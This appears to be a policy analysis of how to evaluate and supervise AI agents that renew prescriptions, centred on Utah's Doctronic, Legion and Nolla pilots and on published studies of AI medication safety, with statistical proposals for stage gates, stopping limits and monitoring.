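| Renewing a drug with a wide margin of safety | Whether anything important has changed | Low |
| Renewing a drug that needs regular tests | The latest results and what they mean | High |
| Changing a dose | How the patient responded to the old dose, and how far to move | High |
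| Stopping a drug | Why someone started it, how to withdraw it and what should replace it | High |
| Writing an initial prescription | The diagnosis, whether it needs a drug, and which one | Highest |

The risk of a medication decision can depend more on the drug than on the task. Slightly increasing the dose of a blood pressure tablet may be safer than continuing the same dose of lithium for someone whose kidneys are failing.

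Stopping a drug can harm a patient, even when it seems the cautious choice. Patients can relapse after stopping lithium, have a stroke after stopping warfarin, or suffer withdrawal symptoms after stopping an antidepressant abruptly. Refusing a renewal can have the same effect. So can a delay. If an agent passes a case to a doctor who replies after the tablets run out, the patient has stopped the drug without anyone deciding that they should. An authority should therefore require the supplier to measure how many patients whose cases the agent passes to a doctor receive an answer before their tablets run out.

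### AI medication reviews on real NHS records

*A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (Normand, Borsi and colleagues, 2025) is the most informative test of AI on medication safety. The team, led by i.AI, a British government unit that builds AI tools for public services, used the records of 2,125,549 adults in Cheshire and Merseyside. The records contained coded entries, such as diagnoses, prescriptions and events at the GP surgery, but not doctors' free-text notes.

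The researchers chose 300 patients. One hundred had shown at least one standard warning sign of unsafe prescribing, such as an anti-inflammatory painkiller for someone with a peptic ulcer. Another hundred were similar patients without a warning sign. The last hundred came from the wider population without warning signs, and the system had flagged half of them as needing action. The researchers then removed 23 patients with poor data, leaving 277.

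The system was gpt-oss-120b, a language model that OpenAI released in August 2025. It read each record, listed any problems and proposed what to do. An experienced clinician then reviewed its answers and found that 206 of the 277 patients had a problem that needed action.

| What the system did for these 206 patients | Patients |
|---|---|
| Flagged that something was wrong | 206 |
| Also identified every problem correctly | 121 |
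| Also proposed the right action | 71 |

The system correctly left alone 59 of the 71 patients without a problem and raised false alarms about the other 12. It flagged every patient who did have a problem, so a supplier could truthfully advertise 100% sensitivity, but its whole answer was right for only about a third of them. Across all 277 patients, its whole answer was right for 130, or 46.9%.

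Even the 100% figure is biased in the system's favour, because the clinician saw the system's answers before forming a judgement. When the researchers ran the system repeatedly on the same patients, it flagged the patients from its first run again 96.4% of the time, so a second run would probably have missed about seven of the 206. Patients it had not flagged at first stayed unflagged only 62.9% of the time. An authority that tests an agent only once on each case will not see this inconsistency.

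The researchers counted 178 failures in 148 patients and sorted them into five kinds:

| Kind of failure | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Acting on too little information | 51 | Stopping a woman's contraceptive pill because of a pregnancy recorded five months earlier, without checking whether she was still pregnant |
| Following a guideline that did not suit the patient | 49 | Restarting all the heart medicines that a frail 80-year-old had stopped nine months before |
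| Misunderstanding how the NHS prescribes | 30 | Treating two strengths of ramipril as a mistake, when together they made up the intended dose |
| Getting a fact wrong | 25 | Implying that Monomil XL, a heart drug, contained clopidogrel, which prevents clots |
| Choosing an unsafe route to the right goal | 23 | Stopping amitriptyline at once instead of reducing it gradually |

Only 14% of the failures were factual errors, so a better drug database would have prevented few of them. Most came from poor judgement about the individual patient. The system also did worse with complicated patients, averaging 0.83 out of 1 for people on up to four medicines but 0.65 for those on fifteen or more. The scores did not vary with the patient's stated ethnicity.

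A clinician judged how much harm each failure would have caused if someone had followed the advice without checking it. The clinician rated 48.3% of the failures as harmless, 43.5% as mildly harmful and 7.5% as moderately harmful. One failure could have caused severe harm because the system recommended stopping verapamil immediately without finding out why the patient took it. None seemed likely to cause death, but with 178 failures, the study was too small to rule out rare fatal ones.

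These figures probably understate what a good system can do at the end of 2026. The researchers lacked the computing power to test the largest models of the time, and models have improved greatly since. They also told the system to be decisive and gave it no way to ask questions or look anything up. Newer models would probably make fewer factual errors and handle complicated patients better, but they still could not use a doctor's note that is missing from the record.

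The results are more encouraging for renewals than they appear from the 46.9% figure, because a renewal agent only has to notice that something is wrong and pass the case on, which this system did best. The study therefore supports using AI to screen prescriptions for a clinician much more than it supports letting AI change them.

Normand and colleagues cite a trial covering 39,849 visits to Nairobi clinics, in which clinicians with an AI safety check made 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. But *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (Sivanathan, Nageswaran and colleagues, 2026) reports on a separate study of sixteen Kenyan clinics, in which an AI system gave harmful recommendations in 7.8% of encounters, most often about medication. Clinicians fully or partly followed the harmful advice in 59% of those cases, although no patient came to harm. Requiring a doctor's approval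 protects patients less if the doctor tends to agree with the software.

### When an agent should hand over

An agent that acts alone needs a reliable way to recognise the cases it should not decide. *The Clinician's Veto* (LaRocco, Tan and colleagues, 2026) proposes three minimum requirements for AI that prescribes. The agent must stop and call a clinician when its confidence falls below a set level, and its confidence figures must be accurate. It must tell the clinician why it is unsure. It must also record its reasoning for each decision, so that others can check it and decide who was responsible for an error.

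The second requirement distinguishes two kinds of doubt. Several drugs may be equally reasonable for a patient, in which case a list of the options helps the clinician choose. Or the patient may be unlike anyone in the agent's training data. In that case, the researchers argue, the agent should show the clinical data and recommend nothing, because a doctor may defer to an unfounded guess.

A survey of 136 American clinicians who prescribe, three-quarters of them physicians, found that only 23.5% supported letting AI renew low-risk drugs without a clinician's approval for patients without complex conditions. For patients with complex conditions, 14% supported it. Support was 5% or less for renewals of high-risk drugs and for any new prescription. About two-thirds said they would not permit AI to prescribe at all without an accurate system for handing over uncertain cases, and only 5.3% wanted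 the AI company to choose the confidence level that triggers a handover.

Most respondents worked in one university hospital system, and people with strong views may have been more likely to reply. The survey also measures what clinicians would accept, not what prevents harm. Even so, its finding about the AI company is another reason for public buyers to set the threshold themselves, as with suicide alerts.

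LaRocco and colleagues call an agent's confidence calibrated when it matches how often the agent is right. If an agent says it is 99% sure about 800 renewals, about eight should be wrong. Suppose it handles 1,000 renewals and acts alone whenever it is at least 95% sure:

| Stated confidence | Renewals | Who decides | Wrong if calibrated | Wrong if overconfident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 800 | Agent | 8 | 40 |
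| 90% | 150 | Clinician | 15 | 30 |
| 70% | 50 | Clinician | 15 | 20 |

The calibrated agent makes eight unchecked errors and refers 200 cases to clinicians, who have a chance to catch another 30 errors. The overconfident agent also refers 200 cases but makes 40 unchecked errors, because it is right only 95% of the time when its stated confidence is 99%. In general, a calibrated agent's expected number of unchecked errors is the sum of (1 − *p*) over the cases it decides alone, where *p* is its confidence in each decision.

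Reading and counting only the escalated cases in the first month would not distinguish the two agents, so clinicians also have to check a random sample of the confident decisions. In a sample of 300, the calibrated agent would make about three errors and the overconfident agent about fifteen.

Those clinicians need more information than the agent had. If they see the same incomplete record, they will approve the agent's mistakes, and it will appear calibrated. For example, they would count the renewal as correct for the heart failure patient whose high potassium only his hospital could see. *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (2026), a November study of diagnosis, tested whether the agent's confidence followed the evidence by rerunning cases with the patient's history withheld or the confirming test results changed to normal. A buyer could run a similar test by removing the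 latest kidney result from a lithium patient's record and requiring the agent to stop.

Some agents may well fail that test. Sivanathan and colleagues cite a study of 1,000 simulated headache consultations in which researchers cut the information available to AI models to 20%. The share of cases in which the models flagged that a decision was not yet possible rose only from 5.2% to 13.8%.

### Why accuracy can rise without safety

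A threshold also fails if an agent is confident about its most dangerous mistakes. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (Wind, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested 34 models on 200 written radiology questions. Radiologists had marked which wrong answers could seriously harm a patient. When the models answered from memory, they chose one of these 12.0% of the time. In about two-thirds of those cases, their confidence, measured by how consistently they gave the same answer when asked repeatedly, was at least 80%.

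The researchers then let the models use reference material. A system that searched and reasoned in several steps was more accurate than a simple search (78.1% against 76.0%), but it made slightly more high-risk errors (10.3% against 9.6%) and more dangerous errors made confidently (8.0% against 5.7%). A buyer who compared only accuracy would have chosen the system that was worse on both safety measures. The percentages come from radiology questions and don't carry over to prescribing, but an authority can use the same method by asking clinicians to mark in advance which wrong medication decisions would be dangerous, then counting those separately.

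Medication benchmarks give conflicting impressions of how good the models are. *RxSafeBench* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) contains 2,443 simulated consultations in which the obvious drug for the symptoms is dangerous for the patient. The models chose between that drug, a safe alternative and an unrelated one. The best model, DeepSeek-R1, chose the safe drug in 59% of cases involving a contraindication and 38% of those involving a drug interaction. Guessing would score 33%, and GPT-4 scored 30% on interactions, which suggests that the models tended to choose the obvious drug.

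Those models are now old, and some of the questions may be unsound. The researchers counted an alternative as safe if their database did not list the relevant risk for it, and GPT-4 rather than a pharmacist scored the cases for inclusion. The benchmark is more useful for identifying an error to test for than for estimating how often current products make it.

*Human-Level and Beyond* (Yang, Bian et al., 2025) found that leading models matched or exceeded pharmacists on some prescription-checking tasks. The questions came from pharmacists' training textbooks, and the 27 pharmacists took a closed-book exam, although they could look things up at work. *SafeMed-R1* (Ding, Bian et al., 2026) compared its authors' own model with junior doctors on 30 written cases. Senior reviewers rated the two about equally correct but gave the model higher marks for medication safety.

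In both studies, the question writers had already gathered the relevant facts, and models can do very well under those conditions. A renewal agent has to get the facts from a patient and a partial record, and AI seems weaker at that. *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice* (2026) describes 120 consultations. The AI's management plans scored fairly close to those of primary care doctors (82% against 90%), but one of its largest shortfalls was in taking a thorough medical history.

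### Doctronic's study of 500 consultations

Doctronic's main published evidence comes from a different task. *Toward the Autonomous AI Doctor* (Hayat, Kudrautsau and colleagues, 2025) examined 500 consecutive online urgent care consultations from March 2025. The patients' median age was 39, and the most common conditions were sinusitis, flu and bronchitis. Doctronic's AI questioned each patient and wrote a note with at least four possible diagnoses and a plan. A clinician then read the note and saw the patient by video.

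GPT-4 compared the two sets of notes. The AI's first diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases, and GPT-4 rated the treatment plans compatible in 99.2%. A physician reviewed 97 cases in which the diagnoses seemed to differ, and preferred the AI's note in 35 and the clinician's in nine. The diagnoses were the same in 36, and in 17 the physician could not tell which note was better. The physician could easily recognise which notes the AI had written. All the paper's authors own shares in Doctronic.

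The study persuaded Doctronic's founders that their system could renew prescriptions safely, and it impressed Utah's Department of Commerce, according to Managed Healthcare Executive (2026). The company also cites the 99.2% figure on the web page for its renewal service.

But the researchers write that their findings "show agreement, not accuracy". They did not follow the patients to learn whether the AI or the clinicians were right, and the clinicians had read the AI's answer before giving their own. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) used a better standard, comparing the AI's suggestions in 98 cases with the diagnosis in the patient's chart eight weeks later.

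Treatment plans were also easy to match. In one of the paper's examples, the AI's leading diagnosis for a sore throat was a viral cold, and its plan included an antibiotic if a test confirmed a streptococcal infection. The clinician learned that the patient's daughter had just had that infection and decided to treat it straight away. GPT-4 judged the two plans to agree.

In another example, a 66-year-old woman had a white coating in her throat, and both the AI and the clinician diagnosed thrush and chose the same drug. GPT-4 counted this as a match on every measure. But the AI's note recorded no recent changes in her medicines, while the clinician found that she had taken the antibiotic metronidazole the week before. The omission made no difference to her thrush treatment, but metronidazole can cause serious bleeding in someone taking warfarin, so the same omission could make a warfarin renewal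 dangerous.

The study contains no renewals, so it doesn't test whether the AI notices an overdue blood test, a drug that has stopped working or a prescription that a hospital has cancelled. The first results from the Utah pilot are more relevant, and they are lower. Reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals that the AI recommended, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*.

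### The evidence to require for each task

The table lists a reasonable minimum of evidence to require before an agent performs each task without a clinician's approval. In every case, the reviewers should be independent of the supplier and have access to the patient's full record.

| Task | Minimum evidence |
|---|---|
| Renewing a drug with a wide margin of safety | 3,000 consecutive real renewals without a serious error, plus test cases in which something important has changed but the patient does not volunteer it |
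| Renewing a drug that needs regular tests | All of the above for that drug, a live link to test results, proof that the agent stops when a result is missing, old or abnormal, and a trial that measures harm such as bleeding or lithium poisoning |
| Changing a dose | A randomised trial against usual care that measures the effect on the patient, such as blood pressure, and how often the dose goes too high or too low |
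| Stopping a drug | A trial that follows patients for several months for withdrawal symptoms and relapse, with a plan for replacing the drug where necessary |
| Writing an initial prescription | A randomised trial against clinicians for each condition, with later follow-up to check the diagnosis |

By the rule of three, 3,000 renewals without a serious error would show that the true rate is probably below one in 1,000. That rate may be acceptable for vitamin D, but a service that renews a million prescriptions a year could still make almost 1,000 serious errors. A large service should therefore keep checking long after it has met the minimum.

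None of the studies described here meets the full standard for any of these tasks. The closest for initial prescriptions is a trial of daGOAT, an algorithm that prescribed a drug to prevent a dangerous complication of transplants. LaRocco and colleagues know of no other published prospective trial of autonomous prescribing. The algorithm analysed patients' laboratory results, and doctors could veto its decisions. The trial supports a narrow use in a hospital with good data, but not a general prescribing agent that relies on what patients type at home.

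The gap remains in research from later in 2026. *Agentic AI in medicine* (2026), a July review, found that most studies of medical agents still rely on public datasets, old records, simulations or limited expert review. The November study of decision agents used past cases to simulate the handover to clinicians. The American College of Physicians (2026) wrote to Utah's licensing board in June, urging strong safeguards and continued physician oversight of AI prescription renewals.

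Evidence would be easiest to collect for low-risk renewals. An agent could process the same renewals as clinicians, without its decisions taking effect, while independent pharmacists with full records checked both sets of decisions. This would expose no patient to the agent's mistakes. It would also show how often clinicians renew the wrong drug, which Utah needs to know before it can say whether its agents are safer.

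## Moving from supervised trial to unsupervised use

Utah is collecting its evidence from real patients. Each of its prescribing pilots has three stages. A doctor checks every prescription before it takes effect in the first stage (prospective review) and after it takes effect in the second (retrospective review). In the third, the doctor checks only a sample. The state therefore has to decide twice for each agent whether the results so far justify less supervision.

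### The terms of three pilots

Doctronic's renewal agent went live in January 2026, covering about 190 medicines, and Legion Health planned to launch its psychiatric renewal agent by the end of the year. In October, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) reported further pilots. They include one for physical therapy after childbirth and one in which an agent from Nolla Health issues initial prescriptions for acne.

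| | Doctronic | Legion | Nolla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Renewals for chronic conditions | Psychiatric renewals | Initial prescriptions for acne |
| Excluded | Controlled drugs, injectables, short courses of antibiotics | Controlled drugs, benzodiazepines, antipsychotics | Everything outside a short list of topical treatments |
| Doctor checks before issue | First 250 patients | First 250 requests | First 100 patients |
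| Doctor checks after issue | Next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 requests | Next 400 patients |
| Afterwards | 5–10% of renewals each month | A random sample each month | A sample each week |

Becker's Hospital Review's *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026) describes Nolla's stages. Doctors will review every case for the first 500 patients, but 400 of those patients will get their prescription before the review. KLIF's *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?* (2026) reports that doctors must still review every case, which holds for those 500 patients.

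Nolla has the hardest task and the smallest trial. A small trial is easier to defend here because trial size should depend mainly on the worst error the agent could plausibly make. An acne cream rarely does serious harm, while a wrongly renewed blood thinner can kill. Five hundred patients are enough to reveal a common mistake, such as treating rosacea as acne.

Legion's escalation triggers are the clearest. According to a summary from the Utah Department of Commerce, its agent must hand the case to a clinician if it detects suicidal thoughts, severe side effects, signs of mania or pregnancy, or if the patient asks for a human. Doctronic's agent must escalate when a case exceeds "predetermined safety thresholds", but the agreement does not define them. An inspector can test Legion's rule by posing as a pregnant patient, but cannot test Doctronic's thresholds without knowing what they are.

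Both companies must send the state monthly reports on the number of renewals accepted and denied, how often doctors agreed, and any complaints or harm. But Doctronic only has to report harm "of which Participant becomes aware". A patient who bleeds after a renewal will probably go to a hospital, where the staff have no reason to tell Doctronic.

### Gaps in the drug lists

The simplest safeguard in these agreements is a list of drugs that the agent may not renew, because it prevents the agent from renewing them wrongly. The list works only if someone checks it drug by drug. Legion's exclusions, as the state summarises them, would not rule out lithium, because it is not a controlled drug, a benzodiazepine or an antipsychotic. An authority that copies these exclusions should add lithium by name.

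The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy wrote in its May memorandum that Doctronic's list leaves out drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. But the list includes levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone whose dose doctors adjust according to blood tests. It also included flecainide, a heart rhythm drug that can cause dangerous rhythms. Several Utah clinicians had reviewed the list before launch and removed other drugs. The office proposed removing flecainide only after members of the state's pharmacy and medical boards criticised the list in public.

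The office also proposed new conditions for drugs that stayed on the list:

- For apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel, which prevent clots, the agent must ask about bleeding, signs of a stroke, new painkillers and planned surgery, and any "yes" sends the case to a doctor. The first supply lasts 30 days, a doctor sees the patient at about day 90 and then twice a year, and current laboratory results must be on file.
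- For prednisone, a steroid, long-term users see a doctor at day 60 and then every quarter. The agent may not renew short courses alone.
- For chlorthalidone, a blood pressure drug that can disturb the body's salts, a blood test must be on file within 30 days of the first refill.

These are good rules, but they undermine the office's argument against requiring access to health records, which it makes in the same memorandum. The office considered letting Doctronic renew a drug only if it could retrieve the patient's record or the patient accepted a free video appointment. It chose instead to have Doctronic recommend these steps and note why patients decline, partly because the list already excluded the drugs for which records matter most. The new conditions show that some of those drugs are still on the list. A better compromise would require the record for any drug that needs a test and leave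 it optional for drugs such as antihistamines.

### What Legion's pass marks can prove

Legion's agent must agree with the reviewing doctor in more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000. Doctronic's agreement requires the company to measure this rate, called concordance, but sets no minimum.

More than 98% of 250 means at least 246 agreements, so Legion can have four disagreements and still pass. Four in 250 is 1.6%, but the true rate could be higher if the agent was lucky. The usual upper limit is the rate *p* at which four or fewer disagreements would happen only 5% of the time:

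Σ C(250, *k*) *p*ᵏ (1 − *p*)²⁵⁰⁻ᵏ = 0.05, summing from *k* = 0 to 4

The calculation gives about 3.6%. In the second stage, where Legion can have nine disagreements, it gives about 1.6%. For serious harm, the rule of three gives the limit directly.

| Result | Highest true rate it is compatible with |
|---|---|
| 4 disagreements in 250 requests | 3.6% |
| 9 disagreements in 1,000 requests | 1.6% |
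| No serious harm in 1,250 requests | About 1 in 400 |
| No serious harm in 30,000 requests | 1 in 10,000 |

Legion could therefore pass both stages without harming anyone and still have an agent that seriously harms one patient in 500. For a service with 100,000 renewals a year, that would be 200 patients.

High concordance can also be almost meaningless when doctors approve nearly every request. If doctors would approve 98.5% of requests, an agent that approved all of them without reading them would disagree with the doctors about four times in 250. It would pass Legion's first stage roughly two times out of three, but would usually fail the second. If doctors would approve 99.5% of requests, it would pass both stages about 96% of the time.

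Whether an agent could pass by approving every request depends on which cases count. If all requests counted, it would fail, because doctors would refuse or query many of them. But Legion's agent first screens out patients with warning signs, and the state's summary doesn't specify whether those cases count towards the 98%. If they don't, an agent that approved everything else could pass, because doctors might well approve nearly all the remaining cases.

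Statisticians correct for this with Cohen's kappa, κ = (*a* − *e*) / (1 − *e*), where *a* is the observed agreement and *e* is the agreement expected by chance. An agent that approves everything has a kappa of zero, even with 98.5% concordance. But kappa becomes unreliable when almost every case is an approval. A better test is to plant some dangerous cases among the ordinary ones, since an agent that approves everything would miss all the dangerous ones.

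The pass marks may also be too strict for a good agent. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, reports that doctors agree with Doctronic's agent about as often as they agree with one another. The first doctor to review the agent's renewals agreed with it 91% of the time. If doctors agree with one another only about 91% of the time, a human doctor in the agent's place would have practically no chance of passing Legion's first stage. Legion's cases may be simpler, but if they aren't, the company will be tempted to loosen the definition of agreement to meet the target.

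### Two doctors and one agreement rate

Doctronic's results show how much the definition matters. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* and Fierce Healthcare both reported the pilot's first five months. The agent recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the rest. When the first doctor did not approve a recommended renewal, a second doctor looked at it. Converted to 1,000 requests, the results are roughly as follows:

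| Agent's decision | Doctors' view | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | First doctor agreed | 655 |
| Renew | First doctor wanted more information, second agreed | 43 |
| Renew | Neither doctor agreed | 22 |
| Escalate | The agent was right to escalate | 193 |
| Escalate | The agent was too cautious | 87 |

Counting a case as agreement if either doctor approved raises the figure from 91% to 97%. Seeking a second opinion is reasonable, since doctors differ and the first one often wanted only a laboratory result. But the second doctor saw only the cases that the first had doubted, so the second opinion could raise the agreement rate but not lower it. A fair test would also send the second doctor a random sample of the first doctor's approvals.

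Agreement with the first doctor falls to about 85% when the escalated cases are included. If "too cautious" means that the doctor would have renewed the drug, kappa is about 0.61. This is much more informative than 98.5% agreement from an agent that approves everything, and it suggests that Doctronic's agent distinguishes easy cases from hard ones.

The doctors worked for Doctronic and judged each renewal on the information the agent had gathered. They could spot a poor decision but might miss a fact the agent had failed to ask about.

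A company that wants to complete more renewals may be tempted to loosen the agent because of the 87 cases in which it was too cautious. Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more. The state's AI office welcomed the caution and wrote that it was not "rushing" to reduce it. Tuning the agent to approve all 87 cases could also lead it to approve some of the 193 that it had been right to escalate. If it approved one in ten of those, it would add about 19 doubtful renewals to the 22 that neither doctor had supported, nearly doubling the total.

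### The figures for January to September

Doctronic also reported data to the state on refill requests from January to September 2026. The Utah Investigative Journalism Project obtained the data, and KUER, a public radio station, published them on 22 October. According to Nonalgorithmic, the data cover 2,317 requests, of which the AI completed fewer than 600. In 13 of the reviewed renewals, both doctors disagreed with the AI over safety concerns. The company has publicly claimed 97% agreement with doctors and no adverse events.

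The AI completed at most about 26% of requests, although it had recommended renewal in 72% of cases during the first five months. The two percentages probably have different denominators. Many people may have dropped out at the identity check or asked for a drug that wasn't on the list, and the 72% may include only cases in which the agent reached a decision. Alternatively, the agent may have escalated far more cases over the summer. A monthly report should therefore count the requests that reached each step, from the first click to the pharmacy, and give the denominator for each percentage.

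Nonalgorithmic reports 13 renewals in which both doctors disagreed with the AI, but not how many renewals were reviewed. If the total was about 600, the rate was 2.2%, close to the 3% in the earlier results. If it was 250, the rate was 5.2%. These rates are more useful as estimates of how often bad renewals might reach the pharmacy once doctors stop checking first than as injury rates, because a doctor could stop a bad renewal before it got there.

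The 97% matches the earlier figure that counted a case as agreement if either of two doctors approved. If it is the same measure, 91% is the fairer number to compare with Legion's 98% pass mark. Doctronic would miss that mark with either number.

The claim of no adverse events is the weakest. Even if it is accurate, zero events in fewer than 600 completed renewals would rule out only rates above about 1 in 200. The claim is also unlikely to be accurate under the usual definition, which counts any harm during treatment, whatever the cause. In the Limbic Care trial, more than a third of fairly healthy adults reported a new health problem within six weeks. Among hundreds of people with chronic illnesses, some would surely have had new health problems in nine months, so the claim probably means that nobody reported an injury that they blamed on the renewal.

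The same caution applies to the state's update after about three months. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy knew of no serious safety incidents at that point, and Doctronic had rated the risk from disagreements between doctors and the agent as minor to moderate at most. Outside security testers found weaknesses in Doctronic's chatbot that a deliberate attacker could exploit, though the office thought harm to typical users was unlikely.

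Doctronic is also collecting evidence slowly. At fewer than 67 completed renewals a month, it would need nearly four years to reach the minimum of 3,000 suggested earlier for low-risk drugs, and more than 37 years to reach 30,000.

The agreement requires prospective review for the first 250 patients in total, but some accounts of the pilot imply an even longer first stage. Medical Economics (2026) reported that doctors would review the first 250 renewals in each drug class. The list has at least nine classes, including heart drugs, eye drops and contraceptives, so this would mean at least 2,250 reviews. Reviewing each class separately is also much safer, because 250 correct renewals of antihistamines are little evidence that the system can renew blood thinners correctly.

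Accounts of the second stage also conflict. The agreement requires doctors to review every renewal for the next 1,000 patients, while Fierce Healthcare reported that the company would sample 10%. If doctors found no serious errors in 1,000 renewals, they could rule out serious error rates above 0.3%, but with 100 renewals they could rule out only rates above 3%. The director of the AI office can amend these terms in writing after consulting the licensing division. The state should publish each amendment before it takes effect.

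### The medical board's objection

The Utah Medical Licensing Board learned of the Doctronic pilot only after it had gone live. Its chair, Alan Smith, said members found out from the news (Perrone, 2026, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*). On 20 April, 11 of the board's 14 members signed a letter asking the state to suspend the pilot immediately pending further discussion. Besides their clinical objections, they argued that people with medical backgrounds should review every such proposal before launch, and that neither AI nor "other financial motivations" should override this.

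The state replied the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the heads of the licensing division and the AI office argued mainly that the pilot already met the standard of care because a doctor still approved every renewal. They also wrote that several medical professionals had reviewed the pilot before launch and that the state had no interest in any company's profits. They objected that the board had written the letter outside a public meeting.

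That is a good reason not to suspend the first stage, provided the doctors review each case properly. It does not justify the next two, the board's main concern, in which the agent acts before a doctor does. The state replied that Doctronic must first demonstrate "consistent safety", and that the office could cancel the pilot if Doctronic missed its safety benchmarks. But the agreement sets no numbers for those benchmarks, so the board could not tell what result would stop the agent from advancing.

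The board's letter has weaknesses too. It describes no injured patient, and it assumes that doctors fully reassess patients at each refill. But the AI office points out in its memorandum that covering doctors often work through a queue of requests with little individual review. Smith was more specific, telling the Associated Press that Doctronic's list includes blood thinners, which become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

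Two other organisations supported the board. The American College of Physicians, which represents 163,000 internal medicine doctors and medical students, asked it to press for continued physician oversight. The board should ask the college whether this means a doctor must read every case, which would rule out the pilot's last stage, or only a sample, in which case the current plan might satisfy the college. The campaign group Public Citizen went further and called for the state to suspend its AI renewal systems pending further study.

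KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* (2026) quotes a critic who wanted the state to suspend and redesign the pilot, partly because a rushed launch could turn the public against AI in general. Doctronic responded that it was following the process as designed and that doctors would stay involved throughout.

The dispute improved the pilot. Within about two weeks, the AI office had proposed removing flecainide, tightening the rules for blood thinners and rewriting the company's liability terms. It has since set up a joint working group with the board. All of this could have happened before the pilot launched and exposed patients to the original terms.

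The state will need the medical board's help even more from now on. Perrone reported in July that a five-member board of AI specialists, none of them doctors, oversees the programme. The slides for the medical board include a request for help evaluating about 40 new proposals. An authority that wants to avoid a similar dispute could require its medical board's written agreement before reducing supervision of any agent. If officials overrule the board, they should publish their reasons and the data.

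### Gates between the stages

A stage gate is a set of conditions that an agent must meet before it works with less supervision. Utah's gates are mostly patient counts, which mainly measure how much the agent has been used. The table below adds conditions for drugs with a wide margin of safety.

| Stage | Who settles each case | What the agent must achieve to move on |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow testing | A clinician who doesn't see the agent's answer | It stops on all of 300 planted dangerous cases |
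| Prospective review | A clinician, by approving or refusing | 3,000 renewals without a serious error, counting those from shadow testing |
| Retrospective review | The agent, with a clinician's check within one working day | 1,000 renewals without reaching a stopping limit |
| Sampling | The agent | This stage lasts as long as the agent is in use |

Shadow testing, in which the agent's decisions have no effect, solves the problem of having too few cases. A large clinic may renew 3,000 prescriptions in a few weeks, while Doctronic completed fewer than 600 in nine months. At five minutes each, an independent clinician could check 3,000 renewals in 250 hours, which is a modest cost for a public authority.

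The planted cases should look ordinary until the agent asks the right question or checks the right record, as with a woman who has recently become pregnant or a man whose hospital took him off the drug last week. If the agent stops on all 300, its miss rate on similar cases is probably below 1%. If it misses one, the company should fix the fault and test the agent on 300 new cases, because reusing the old ones would partly test whether the agent had memorised them.

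The reviewers should record both whether they agreed with the agent and whether each error was dangerous. Two clinicians should independently review a random tenth of the cases to show how often clinicians disagree with each other. An agent has done well if it disagrees with clinicians no more often than they disagree with each other, and its errors are no more dangerous than theirs.

Retrospective review is the riskiest change in the sequence because the patient can collect and take the tablets before anyone reads the case. A check within one working day is useful for a cholesterol drug, which does little harm in a day, but much less useful for drugs that can cause bleeding or a dangerous heart rhythm. Those drugs should stay in prospective review until they have passed their own trial. Limiting the first unsupervised supply to 30 days also reduces the harm from unnoticed mistakes.

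Deadlines can put pressure on these decisions. The 12-month Doctronic agreement began when the parties signed it in October 2025, but the service did not open until January. At its actual pace, Doctronic would have needed about 19 months to complete 1,250 renewals. The state may extend the agreement once, by up to a year. A company in this position has good reason to ask for easier requirements, and a state that wants results to publish has good reason to agree. It would be better to start the term with the first patient and let it run until the agent passes or fails.

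### When to stop

Unsupervised use should end immediately, without waiting for a statistical test, if a renewal may have contributed to a death or hospital admission, if the agent approves a drug that isn't on the list, or if a hard stop fails. A hard stop has failed if, for example, the agent renews a drug that is dangerous in pregnancy for a woman who has said she is pregnant.

Less serious errors need a numerical limit, because even a good agent will make a few by chance. Suppose an authority defines an unsafe approval as one that a clinician with the full record would have refused on safety grounds, and will accept such approvals in 0.5% of renewals. It should then expect about five in 1,000 renewals. The limits below are high enough that an agent with this error rate would rarely reach them.

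| Renewals reviewed | Pause if unsafe approvals reach | Chance of pausing if the true rate is 0.5% | Chance of pausing if the true rate is 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 5 | 1% | 56% |
| 500 | 7 | 1% | 87% |
| 1,000 | 11 | 1% | 99% |

The chance of wrongly pausing an acceptable agent at any of the three checks is below 4%. An agent four times worse than the authority will accept has about an even chance of passing the first check but almost no chance of passing the last, so passing a trial of 250 cases should not lead straight to unsupervised use. The 0.5% is only an illustration, and the authority should choose a lower figure for drugs that can do more harm.

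Renewals should continue while the agent is paused, with doctors again approving each one before it takes effect, because a patient who runs out of tablets can also come to harm. The company must therefore keep enough doctors available even after the agent has been given more independence. Any reviewing doctor should be able to pause the agent, but only the authority should be able to end the pause.

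### Monitoring once doctors stop checking every case

In Doctronic's last stage, doctors will review 5–10% of renewals each month. A percentage is a poor way to set the sample size because it gives too little information when volume is low. At the pilot's pace of fewer than 67 renewals a month, 10% is about seven cases. Even if one renewal in 20 were unsafe, a sample of seven would include no unsafe renewals about 70% of the time.

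A fixed minimum number of reviews works better. Reviewers could read 300 renewals a month, or all of them if there are fewer. Finding no serious errors in 300 reviews suggests a serious error rate below 1%, and finding none in a year of 300 reviews a month suggests a rate below about 1 in 1,200. Reviewers should choose more cases involving riskier drugs or patients who take many medicines, then calculate the overall error rate separately so that this choice does not distort it.

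Transcripts don't show what happened to the patient afterwards, so the company should contact patients about a month after each unsupervised renewal and ask about side effects, hospital visits and whether they took the drug. With patients' consent, the authority should also match renewals to hospital and death records, which would catch cases where a patient bleeds and never tells Doctronic. For comparison, the authority should collect the same information on patients whose doctors renewed the same drugs.

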